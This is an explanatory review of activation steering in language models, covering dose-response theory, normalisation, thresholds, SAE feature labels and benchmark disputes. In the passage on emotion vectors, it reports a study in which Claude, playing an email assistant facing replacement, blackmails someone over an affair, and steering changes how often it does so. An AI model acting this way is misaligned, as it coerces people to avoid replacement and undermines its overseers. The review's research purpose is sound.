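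In this example, a strength of 1 turns the probabilities for an upper-case prompt into exactly those for a lower-case prompt. A strength above 1 makes the difference larger than it is in the training data.

### Small doses cost little

For the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, the theory gives a simple rule near zero:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \times \text{average variance of the shifts}$$

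The variance is taken over the unsteered probabilities for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, so a small step in either direction barely changes the loss.

The benefit of steering does have a linear term. In the joy example, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in the concept's probability, from 1.0 to 2.2 points. The damage quadruples, from 0.0006 to 0.0025, but is still tiny.

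The rule fails at large steering strengths. In the joy example, it predicts an increase of 0.94 at a strength of 4, but the true increase is 3.1.

Assuming perfect training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. But if a real model slightly underestimated how often people write joyful words, steering it slightly towards joy could lower its loss.

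### At very large doses, the prompt stops mattering

In the toy model, the loss would go on rising indefinitely, as the words with the largest shift took all the probability. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises the residual stream. Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length. One common version, for a vector with $d$ coordinates, is

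$$\text{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\odot g$$

where $g$ is a learned list of weights, one for each coordinate.

After steering, the stream at the end of the network is $h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$. Here $h$ is the stream at the point of intervention and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalised input, so $R(\alpha)$ stays within a fixed bound however large the dose becomes. Eventually $\alpha v$ is far longer than the other two terms, and the final normalisation leaves almost nothing but the direction of $v$:

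$$\text{logits} \to W\,\text{LN}(v)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so the model would give the same next-word probabilities after a recipe as after a legal contract, and its loss would level off at some high value. These limiting logits are finite, so several words can share the probability, whereas in the toy model only the words with the largest shift would keep any.

Normalisation also explains why lengthening the steering vector has less and less effect as the effect levels off. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 100 and is at right angles to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 100 turns the stream by 45 degrees. A vector twice as long turns it by 63 degrees in total, and one five times as long turns it by only 79.

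Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tried to separate the effect of turning the stream from that of lengthening it. In seven language models, a simple classifier could recognise concepts such as toxicity or positive sentiment almost as well from the stream's direction alone as from the whole vector. A classifier given only the length did little better than chance.

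The length of the residual stream still affected whether the model could write normally. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned the stream strongly towards a concept, letting its length grow by 20% gave lower perplexity than keeping it fixed. At high strengths, modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the intended effect. The usual steering coefficient changes direction and length together, so a curve plotted against it doesn't separate their effects.

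### When there are only two answers

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach a similar S-shaped curve by another route. They treat a model as if it were weighing up whether to act out a persona. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the persona, and steering changes how plausible it was to begin with. If $p$ is the probability of the persona's answer, $m$ the steering strength and $N$ the number of examples, their formula is

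$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

with four constants to fit. Steering and examples simply add up, so a prompt with more examples needs a smaller dose to reach 50%.

They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. After seeing up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, the model had to answer Yes or No to whether it would say a given statement. On data left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. But the formula fits averages better than individual responses, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

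The S-shape also held only over a limited range of strengths, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths, the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even after a long run of examples.

Competition between words can't explain this reversal. With only two answers, one has the largest shift and the other the smallest, so the toy model predicts a steady rise for one and a steady fall for the other. The large-dose limit is a better candidate. The persona's answer was Yes for half the statements and No for the rest, so a model that ignored the prompt would match the persona half the time, whichever answer it gave more often. A model that became equally likely to answer Yes or No to every statement would also match half the time on average.

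### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared their predictions with eleven language models. The smallest was a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts:

- moods and traits: apathetic, depression, evil, humorous, impolite, joy, lying, optimistic and sycophancy
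- topics: coding, mathematics and medicine

(The one-layer model had a simpler target, words in capitals.)

For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages in the first person as if it were the concept. The negative set was usually 500 passages the steered model wrote from an empty prompt, but some runs used passages about the opposite concept. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' average activations, and in most runs the researchers added it at every position in the prompt.

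To look for bumps, they found the eight most likely next tokens for each prompt at a strength of 200, then traced each token's probability back down to a strength of zero. Most tokens had a bump and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. The pattern held when they rebuilt the vectors from new samples of passages, and even when they used only 10 passages in each set. These tokens aren't a fair sample of the vocabulary, though, because choosing the most likely tokens at the highest strength favours those that rise.

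The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would win. It says the winners should be the tokens with the largest shifts, which was generally true when the researchers steered the last layer, but not when they steered a middle layer. When they steered early layers, bumps still appeared, but fewer of the tokens were related to the concept.

The concept curves came from sampled answers, each of which Gemma 3 12B marked 1 or 0 for the concept. Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped, but there were plenty of exceptions:

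- Curves for early layers were erratic.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Lying gave messier curves than joy did.
- Over some ranges of strength, a dash or full stop became the likeliest token and the text degenerated, which broke the S-shape.

Another exception was partly due to errors by the judge. As the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped, and rose again. The early rise came from text with words such as *cold* and *sad*, which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. When the researchers gave the judge examples of what not to count, most of the early rise disappeared. The correction seems fair, since such words don't indicate evil, but they made it after seeing that the curve didn't fit the pattern. Other judges trained to follow instructions also gave S-shaped curves, while a small model without such training was unreliable.

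The original judge could also hide a reversal at high doses, because it accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A model that could only repeat *happiness* would score 100% for joy.

The loss results were the clearest. In every model, loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest around zero steering, rose as the researchers steered in either direction, and leveled off at large doses. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as the researchers steered more strongly toward evil.

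An S-shaped average curve is weak evidence for this theory, because averaging over prompts with different thresholds would also produce one. A more direct test would be to plot the log ratio of two words' probabilities against the dose. The toy model predicts a straight line with the same slope for every prompt, and normalisation should bend the line only at large doses.

### What the theory leaves out

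Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts mix several concepts and that a concept like lying has no list of words of its own. They deal mainly with the probability of a single next word, but in a long answer each word changes the context for the next.

The toy model's biggest omission is probably the layers between the intervention and the output. These layers can strengthen a change in the residual stream, cancel it, or respond only when it is large enough. The rate formula still holds if the constant shift $M_z$ is replaced with the slope of the word's logit at the current dose, because the formula is a property of the softmax. But those slopes can change with the dose, so their average no longer has to rise. A word's probability could peak twice, and the target concept's probability could fall. A real threshold, at which a later layer suddenly starts to respond, would have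 to come from these layers, because nothing in the toy model could produce one.

The toy model has no layers, so it can't predict how the right steering strength depends on depth either. In *Look Before You Steer*, a set of steering coefficients that worked at one layer made the text incoherent when applied two layers later, where the activations were about 2.5 times as large.

The theory doesn't cover SAE features either, and the paper leaves them to future work, but part of the argument still applies. If an experimenter adds a feature's direction $d_i$ just before the output and we ignore normalisation, each word's logit shift is its row of $W$ multiplied by $d_i$, and most words will again have a single peak. But unlike a steering vector made from positive and negative prompts in the toy model, an SAE direction isn't guaranteed to raise the logit of every word in its concept, so the concept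 as a whole might also rise and then fall.

### Does a larger dose mean a more intense concept?

A more intuitive view is that stronger steering makes the same concept more intense. Chris Olah gives a version of this view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, where he lists "intensity as scaling" among the properties of a linear representation. Doubling a feature's vector should double the intensity of whatever it represents, and only a change of direction should alter its meaning. Olah isn't confident that this definition will last.

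The claim is about what a vector represents, so it can be true even if no word's probability rises steadily. In the joy example, *happy* becomes less likely as *ecstatic* becomes more likely. We would expect this from a model that was becoming more joyful, so the fall in *happy* is not evidence against greater intensity.

But a word's shift measures how distinctive the word is, not how intense it is. Suppose that *smile* makes up 1% of the words in joyful text and 0.5% elsewhere, while *confetti* makes up 0.01% in joyful text and 0.0001% elsewhere. The shifts are 0.7 for *smile* and 4.6 for *confetti*. Starting from ordinary text, *confetti* becomes more likely than *smile* at a strength of about 2.2, although it is 100 times rarer in joyful text and no more joyful.

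At a strength of 200, the words that became likely included *hilarious* but also *fidget* when steering towards humour, and *thieves* and *truth* when steering towards lying. At that strength, a model may be producing words associated with a concept without expressing the concept more strongly.

The eleven-model tests can't show whether a higher dose makes the concept more intense or only makes it appear more often, because the judge gave only a yes or no. A researcher could take the answers that express joy at each dose and rate how joyful they are. If the ratings stay level while the number of such answers grows, the dose controls only how often the concept appears.

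## What thresholds and changes of regime have steering experiments found?

Most experiments that steer a model at a range of strengths find that weak steering has no visible effect, stronger steering produces the intended behaviour, and still stronger steering makes the text incoherent. The strengths at which these changes occur depend on the feature, the prompt and the layer. The changes can also look sharper in the text than they are inside the network because of how researchers sample and score answers. For one feature that a researcher tested at many strengths, every activation seen in ordinary text falls in the range with no visible effect.

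### At and beyond the natural maximum

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic fixed the Arabic-script feature of their one-layer model at the highest activation they had observed. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 to continue, it wrote Arabic script. A year later, Templeton and colleagues raised the transit feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to 5 times its highest observed activation and the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times. When asked how to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally answered "Walk", but with the transit feature raised, it suggested walking across a bridge.

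The researchers clamped features in both the prompt and the answer, typically to values between −10 and 10 times the maximum activation. The value needed varied from feature to feature. ReLU prevents activations from going below zero, so every negative value is also outside the natural range. With the code-error feature clamped to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. Ablation, which sets the feature to zero, would have been a smaller change and might not have had the same effect.

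A single result at 10 times the maximum says little about what a feature does at ordinary strength. Here are three invented features, with the share of the full effect at each dose:

| How the effect grows | Half the maximum | The maximum | 10 times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the dose | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Quickly, then levels off | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only above 3 times the maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% |

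An experimenter who tested only the largest dose couldn't tell these features apart, and the third has no effect at all on ordinary text.

Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that a feature normally acts together with related ones offers a reasonable defence of large doses. Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 40. A passage about the bridge activates five related features at their maximum of 10 each, which together supply 50. An experimenter who raises only one of these features has to take it above 40, or four times its maximum, to activate the neuron. The neuron is then in an ordinary state, but any neuron that depends on that feature alone receives more than four times the largest input it would get from real text.

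### From no effect to gibberish

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the Golden Gate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an SAE feature from layer 15. The feature's top examples all clearly refer to the Eiffel Tower, and its highest activation in the data was 4.77. Louapre added increasing multiples of the feature's direction while the model answered 50 prompts. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency.

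| Dose added | Mentions of the tower | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | None | About the same as without steering |
| 5 to 10 | Increasingly common | Falls abruptly, at around 7 to 9 |
| Above 10 | Less common again | Gibberish, such as the letter E repeated |

The first regime covers the feature's whole natural range, so anyone who raised the feature only to levels found in real text would have concluded that it does nothing. That could easily be wrong, since the feature might change some logits without changing which words the model writes, or might matter more in a passage about Paris, where related features are already active.

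The best compromise was a dose of 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's maximum and about half the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Ten times the maximum would be almost three times the stream's typical length. If the feature's direction is at right angles to the stream, a dose of 8.5 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, and ten times the maximum turns it by about 70. In Llama, doses above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre couldn't explain why Claude tolerated such large multiples. One possible reason is that the bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller share of the length of Claude's stream.

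Even the best steering strength often failed. On 400 prompts, the average scores were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Louapre also took the harmonic mean of each answer's three scores, which is 0 if any score is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. This harmonic mean averaged 0.44, so at least 56% of the answers scored 0 on at least one of the three. When Louapre instead told the unsteered model to mention the tower, it averaged 1.67.

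One difficulty was that different prompts needed different doses. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a dose of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre also steered eight Eiffel Tower features together, from four layers, and did only slightly better than with one. This is weak evidence against the idea that large doses make up for missing related features, because Louapre deliberately left out features for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, which one would expect to be active alongside the Eiffel Tower feature in real text.

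### How much steering a model can take

The most consistent finding is that strong steering damages a model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly high between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The researchers were surprised to find the same range for all 29 features.

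Testing nine strengths can't locate a boundary very precisely. If the strengths were evenly spaced, they would be 5 apart, so one feature's accuracy could start to fall at 5.5 and another's at 9.5 without the plot showing any difference. The researchers also estimated each accuracy from 10 sampled answers per question, which added noise.

The Golden Gate demonstration used a strength of 10, well outside this range, yet Claude could still hold a conversation about being a bridge. The two results are compatible because a model can lose a lot of accuracy on a knowledge test before its sentences stop making sense, so where breakdown begins depends on the test. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar loss of accuracy in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Clamping features that make the model refuse harmful requests lowered its scores on tests of facts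 and reasoning, even though it never refused a test question.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a feature with no effect on the model would have a very wide safe range in Anthropic's plot. This objection is right about the MMLU scores, but Anthropic also measured intended effects within the safe range. For example, raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Some of the 29 features clearly affected the model within the safe range, though this doesn't show that all of them did.

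Anthropic suggests that adding a vector may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. If so, multiplying features that are already active might do less damage at the same strength, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Emotions in small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports one of the sharpest changes. Jeong made a vector for each of 20 emotions by subtracting a model's average activations on neutral text from its average on emotional text. Jeong tested nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, at doses from 0.005 to 0.05 of the residual stream's norm.

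In one test, GPT-2 continued an aggressive prompt while Jeong steered it towards calm. A separate classifier then judged the emotion in the text:

| Dose | Probability of anger | Probability of joy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 4.1% | 52.7% |

Jeong calls this the flip point, but tested no doses between 0.01 and 0.02. The model always chose the most likely next word, so each dose produced only one text. The difference between two such texts can look dramatic even if the logits changed only slightly, because replacing one early word can change the rest of the text.

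The doses are also larger than they look, and not comparable with doses at a single layer, because Jeong added the vector at each of GPT-2's 12 layers. If the stream's length stayed the same throughout, a dose of 0.02 would total 24% of that length by the last layer. If the length grew in proportion to depth, the total would be 13% of the final length.

Besides the flip point, Jeong distinguishes a best dose and a collapse point, and recommends starting at 0.005 in any model. The models collapsed in different ways. The table gives the perplexity of the steered text, measured with another language model, for the versions without instruction tuning.

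| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical (still coherent) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive collapse |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |

Jeong's three regimes classify models at one high dose, rather than describing ranges of dose that each model passes through. GPT-2 might also collapse at 0.1. Depth may explain some of the contrast, since Llama and Qwen each have 28 layers and so received the vector more than twice as many times as GPT-2.

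The classification of Gemma 2 is doubtful. Jeong attributes Gemma 3's fall in perplexity to the model repeating one word, since repetitive text has low perplexity. Gemma 2's perplexity fell much further, so its text may have been repetitive too.

Starting at 0.03, below the highest dose, Qwen also inserted Chinese words related to the emotion, such as the word for "invade" when Jeong steered it towards hostility.

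An effect can also reverse while the text still makes sense. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and knows of an affair it could use for blackmail. According to Jeong's summary, steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering towards calm reduced it to zero.

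Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led Claude to reveal the affair publicly, which destroyed its leverage. A curve showing only blackmail would rise and then fall because a more aggressive action had replaced it, and a reader could mistake the fall for anger losing its effect. Similarly, *ecstatic* replaces *happy* when a model is steered strongly towards joy.

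### Each feature has its own threshold

Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate Anthropic's steering results with Llama 3.1 8B and a separate dictionary for each of its 32 layers. The basic method worked, but the useful steering coefficient varied widely. A coffee feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at a coefficient of 2. A feature for sadness worked at 10, and one for phrases such as *would have* worked at 15. A feature for lists worked at 5 on one prompt and 15 on another.

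For a feature about coffee and health, the thresholds were close together. Given the same prompt about a favourite drink, the model answered coffee at a steering coefficient of 5. At 6, it named hot tea first and coffee later. At 8, it still began with tea, but its grammar had started to fail.

Their coefficient differs from Anthropic's and Louapre's. They describe multiplying the feature's existing activation by the coefficient and adding the result, so a coefficient of 5 makes the feature six times as strong. Part of the variation between features could therefore come from how active each one already was on the prompt.

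They also report, as a general impression from examples rather than a measured result, that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little influence. Each layer has its own dictionary, so moving to another layer also changes the feature being steered.

McKenzie and colleagues measured thresholds more systematically by searching for the steering strength that gave each feature an average score of 30. This strength is hard to find because most answers are all or nothing, so a single score can be misleading.

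McKenzie and colleagues used probabilistic bisection, which treats the half of the possible range that looks wrong as less likely but keeps it in the search. Ordinary bisection tests the middle of the range, discards the half that looks wrong, and repeats, so one unlucky result could lead the search into the wrong half for good.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and each test has a 70% chance of correctly showing whether it is above or below the tested dose. A low score at a dose of 5 raises the probability that the threshold is below 5 from 50% to 70%. The next test is at about 3.6, because the threshold is now equally likely to be above or below that dose. There is still a 30% probability that the threshold is above 5, so later tests can move the search back to that range.

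### When a steered answer returns to the question

McKenzie and colleagues used these thresholds to study what they call endogenous steering resistance, in which a steered model corrects itself partway through its answer. This happens mainly at intermediate doses. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though with an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

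Across 4,877 steered answers, 7.4% contained an explicit restart, and 3.8% of all answers improved after one. In each of four smaller models, fewer than 1% of answers improved after a restart. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

They then applied the same ten doses to all the features. Successful corrections were most common slightly below the typical threshold. This makes sense, because a weak dose leaves nothing to correct and a strong one prevents the model from writing a coherent correction. But the peak was only about two of roughly 226 answers (1.0%), so its position is very uncertain.

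Restarts of any kind peaked at 2.7% in this uniform-dose sweep, compared with 7.4% when each feature had its own dose. McKenzie and colleagues explain that a uniform dose is too strong for some features and too weak for others. Averaging the curves over features would hide the behaviour, just as averaging over prompts can hide individual thresholds.

Restarts don't require the model to detect the steering, although the word "resistance" suggests that it does. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a good correction harder.

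On-topic words account for only about half of the improvement after a restart. The steered model's answers scored 8.7 with no help and 30.4 when they began with ordinary on-topic text, while the text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Some of the remaining improvement may come from selection, since the comparison included only corrections that had already raised the score.

Certain features seem to contribute to self-correction. Ablating 26 features associated with it reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful corrections. A prompt telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7%.

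These doses don't correspond to natural activations. The dictionary came from layer 50, but the researchers added its directions at layer 33, where they got better results. The behaviour also isn't specific to SAE features, because vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of successful corrections (3.6%).

Louapre saw something similar in the Eiffel Tower model, whose output sometimes identified the model as the tower and then retracted this. Clamping the feature produced more mentions of the tower than adding its direction did. Louapre suggests that other features may suppress the tower concept when it becomes too strong, and that clamping counteracts them, but hasn't tested this.

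### Sharp changes from sampling and scoring

Some apparent thresholds may come from how a model turns probabilities into text. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the prompt "My favorite sport is" and increased the strength of a tennis feature. The model's answer was baseball without steering, soccer at a coefficient of 1 and tennis at 2. They say the switch to soccer is unexplained and suggest that the feature's label may be wrong.

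A fixed random seed could produce the same sequence. One way to sample a word is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, and pick the one that contains a random number. With a fixed seed, the random number is the same at every dose. Suppose that it is 0.40 and that steering only makes tennis likelier:

| Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Word at 0.40 |
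|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | 25% | Baseball |
| 36% | 24% | 40% | Soccer |
| 18% | 12% | 70% | Tennis |

Soccer becomes less likely at every step, but the model still outputs it at the middle dose. Samplers differ, so this may not be what happened in Llama, but printing the three probabilities would show whether it was. Ronge and colleagues used the same seed throughout, so results from a few neighbouring doses can't show whether a change is a real effect of the feature.

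Long answers can also create a threshold. Suppose each equal step in dose makes each sentence about ten times as likely to mention the Eiffel Tower, from 0.1% to 1% to 10%. In a 20-sentence answer, the chance of at least one mention rises from 2% to 18% to 88%. The log odds for a single sentence rise almost linearly with dose, but a judge who scores whole answers would see little effect at first and then a large jump. In a five-sentence answer, the chances would be 0.5%, 5% and 41%, so the same feature would seem to need a larger dose.

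The upper boundary also depends on the sampling settings. When Louapre made sampling less random and penalised repeated words, the answers became less repetitive and more fluent at the same dose. McKenzie and colleagues also used a repetition penalty, so their models might have broken down at lower doses without it.

Normalisation reduces the prompt's influence as the dose grows, which could explain why the text at very high doses is so uniform. Because this reduction is gradual, it can more easily explain why an effect levels off than why the quality of Llama's answers fell so abruptly between doses of 7 and 9.

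### Could the network have real plateaus?

If a threshold isn't due to sampling or scoring, it has to come from the layers after the intervention. One possibility is an activation plateau, a region where small changes to the residual stream barely affect the final output. When a change is large enough to cross the region's boundary, the output changes sharply.

A single neuron can behave this way. If a later neuron has an offset of −6 and receives the steered feature with a weight of 1, its output is zero for every dose up to 6 and then rises with the dose. Plateaus could also prevent errors in a network that stores many features in overlapping directions, because small accidental activations, which unrelated features would constantly cause, would have no effect.

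The Eiffel Tower feature is a good candidate for an effect of this kind, because its direction directly promotes hardly any relevant words. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens whose logits it raises most include *lump*, *stalk* and *Vintage*, each with a weight of about 0.07. If we ignore normalisation, a dose of 8.5 would add only about 0.6 to those logits. The mentions of the tower must therefore come mostly from what later layers do with the feature, and those layers could have a threshold.

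The sweep recorded only sampled answers, so it can't show whether smaller doses also change the network's activations. A direct test would use one prompt and one token position, raise the dose in small steps, and measure how far the final layer's activations move from their unsteered values, with a random direction as a control. If the activations hardly move until the dose reaches about 7 and then shift suddenly, the threshold is in the network. If they move steadily from the first step, the feature has an effect throughout its natural range, and the threshold appears only in the sampled answers.

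## Does knowing what activates a feature tell you what steering it will do?

Knowing what activates a feature helps predict what steering it will do, but less than one might expect. A description can fail to predict steering because it came from too narrow a part of the activation range, as when a feature that mostly responds to dogs gets the label "snow". Describing the whole range fixes that problem, but the description can still fail because it covers what activates the feature and not what the feature does to the output. Even a good description will seem wrong if the steering was too weak to change anything or strong enough to ruin the text, so a failed steering experiment doesn't show by itself what went wrong.

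### A correct label with an unexpected effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a feature of Google's Gemma 2 that is most active on the word *primary*. At the lowest of three strengths, the model wrote about a woman dressed in black, with no apparent effect from the steering. At the highest, it repeated the word *school*, as though the previous word had been *primary*. They count the middle strength as having no effect too, but the model wrote about a teacher, so the same effect may already have begun.

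The label correctly describes what activates the feature, and examples from the rest of its activation range would probably only confirm it. But the feature seems to carry the information that *primary* has just appeared, so strengthening the feature promotes whatever usually follows that word.

More activation data can't always tell you what steering a feature will do. If features A and B always have the same activation but only B affects the output, A's activation predicts the output perfectly at every level, even though steering A does nothing. Guo and colleagues give an example like this and prove a more general result. For any model, you can add a term to the output that is zero for every activation ordinary prompts produce but nonzero in the steering direction. Every statistic computed from ordinary prompts stays the same, while the effect of steering can take any size and either sign.

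The proof applies when steering moves the activations in a direction in which the prompts' activations never vary. In the experiments, nearly all of the typical steering vector lay outside the observed variation, partly because each group had at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 10 directions. More prompts would cover more directions, but researchers can also compute the gradient from the network itself. In 28 comparisons at a dose of one maximum activation, the gradient identified the candidate feature with the largest steering effect 16 times. A statistical score based on activations did so 3 times, and a linear regression once.

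### AxBench and the replies

The dispute over steering with SAE features goes back largely to *AxBench*, published in January 2025. It took its concepts from published descriptions of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 for each layer it tested. The researchers steered the models toward these concepts while the models answered ordinary instructions. Each response was marked from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, and its score was the harmonic mean of the three marks. Louapre later used the same scoring for the Eiffel Tower feature. Steering with SAE features averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for simply asking the model to include the concept and 0.615 for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

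The researchers used labelled examples of each concept to pick the feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where guessing gives 0.5, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Features that were much better at detecting a concept were therefore no better at producing it. The paper still attributes the weak steering partly to the published descriptions, which often name single words and miss broader ideas.

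Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had often steered with the wrong kind of feature. They multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly, then calculate two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear among those 20.
- The output score is roughly how much more probable the best-placed of the 20 tokens becomes after the prompt "In my experience," when they steer the feature at one large dose.

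Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. The *primary* feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

They then reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B and left out features with low output scores:

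| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as *AxBench* reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31 about three quarters of the gain came from the rerun alone. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's gain. The filter also removes concepts from the test without finding better features for them, while the LoRA average covers every concept.

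A feature with a low output score can still steer the model. Steering the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama makes the model mention the tower, even though the feature directly promotes tokens such as *lump* and *stalk* and so would probably fail the filter.

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, gives some evidence that descriptions based on activations can help predict what steering will do. It labels features with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. For each post, it calculates the share of tokens on which a feature is active, then labels the feature with the tag that this share best predicts. Any nonzero activation counts, so the labels don't depend on top examples. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, it keeps the 50 best matches on each forum. Steering with these features scored about as high as the benchmark's LoRA figure on several forums. Leaving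 out the output score made only a modest difference.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that what activates a feature reveals little about what steering it will do. But the method changed the concepts as well as the labels. Tags such as *baseball* are simple, and prompting also scored higher on them. The features it selected steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so some of the gain came from choosing different features. *AxBench* had to find a feature for every concept on its list, while this method could keep only its best matches, which may explain much of the disagreement.

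A concept may also be spread over several features, so that each is described correctly but produces only part of the effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. Some lower-ranked features steered about as well as the top ones when their directions resembled that of a classifier for the behaviour.

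### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they ran a detection test on descriptions of 1,000 features per SAE. To measure steering, they scored 100 of those features in the same way as *AxBench*.

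Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It wasn't clearly different from zero at any other level of sparsity, but each level had only 15 SAEs.

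These figures compare averages for whole dictionaries. A dictionary could score well on both measures even if its most interpretable features were not the ones that steered well, so the study can't show how well a feature's description predicts what steering it will do.

Wang and colleagues next selected features by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They amplified each feature once and measured the change in token confidence, defined as

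$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where the sum covers the $k$ likeliest tokens. They read a fall in $C_k$ as greater confidence, although moving probability from the other top tokens to the likeliest one actually raises it. With two tokens at 50% each, $C_2$ is 0.69, and at 99% and 1% it is 2.3. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
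|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new measure more than doubled the steering score without using the description. Wang and colleagues report an average advantage of 52.5% over the output score, but the scores in the table imply 41%, 37% and 13%. Averaging the percentages over individual SAEs might explain the difference.

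They also report that the link with interpretability disappears after selection, with a tau of −0.07. But that tau measures how interpretability relates to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. An SAE that steered badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain, so the more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection.

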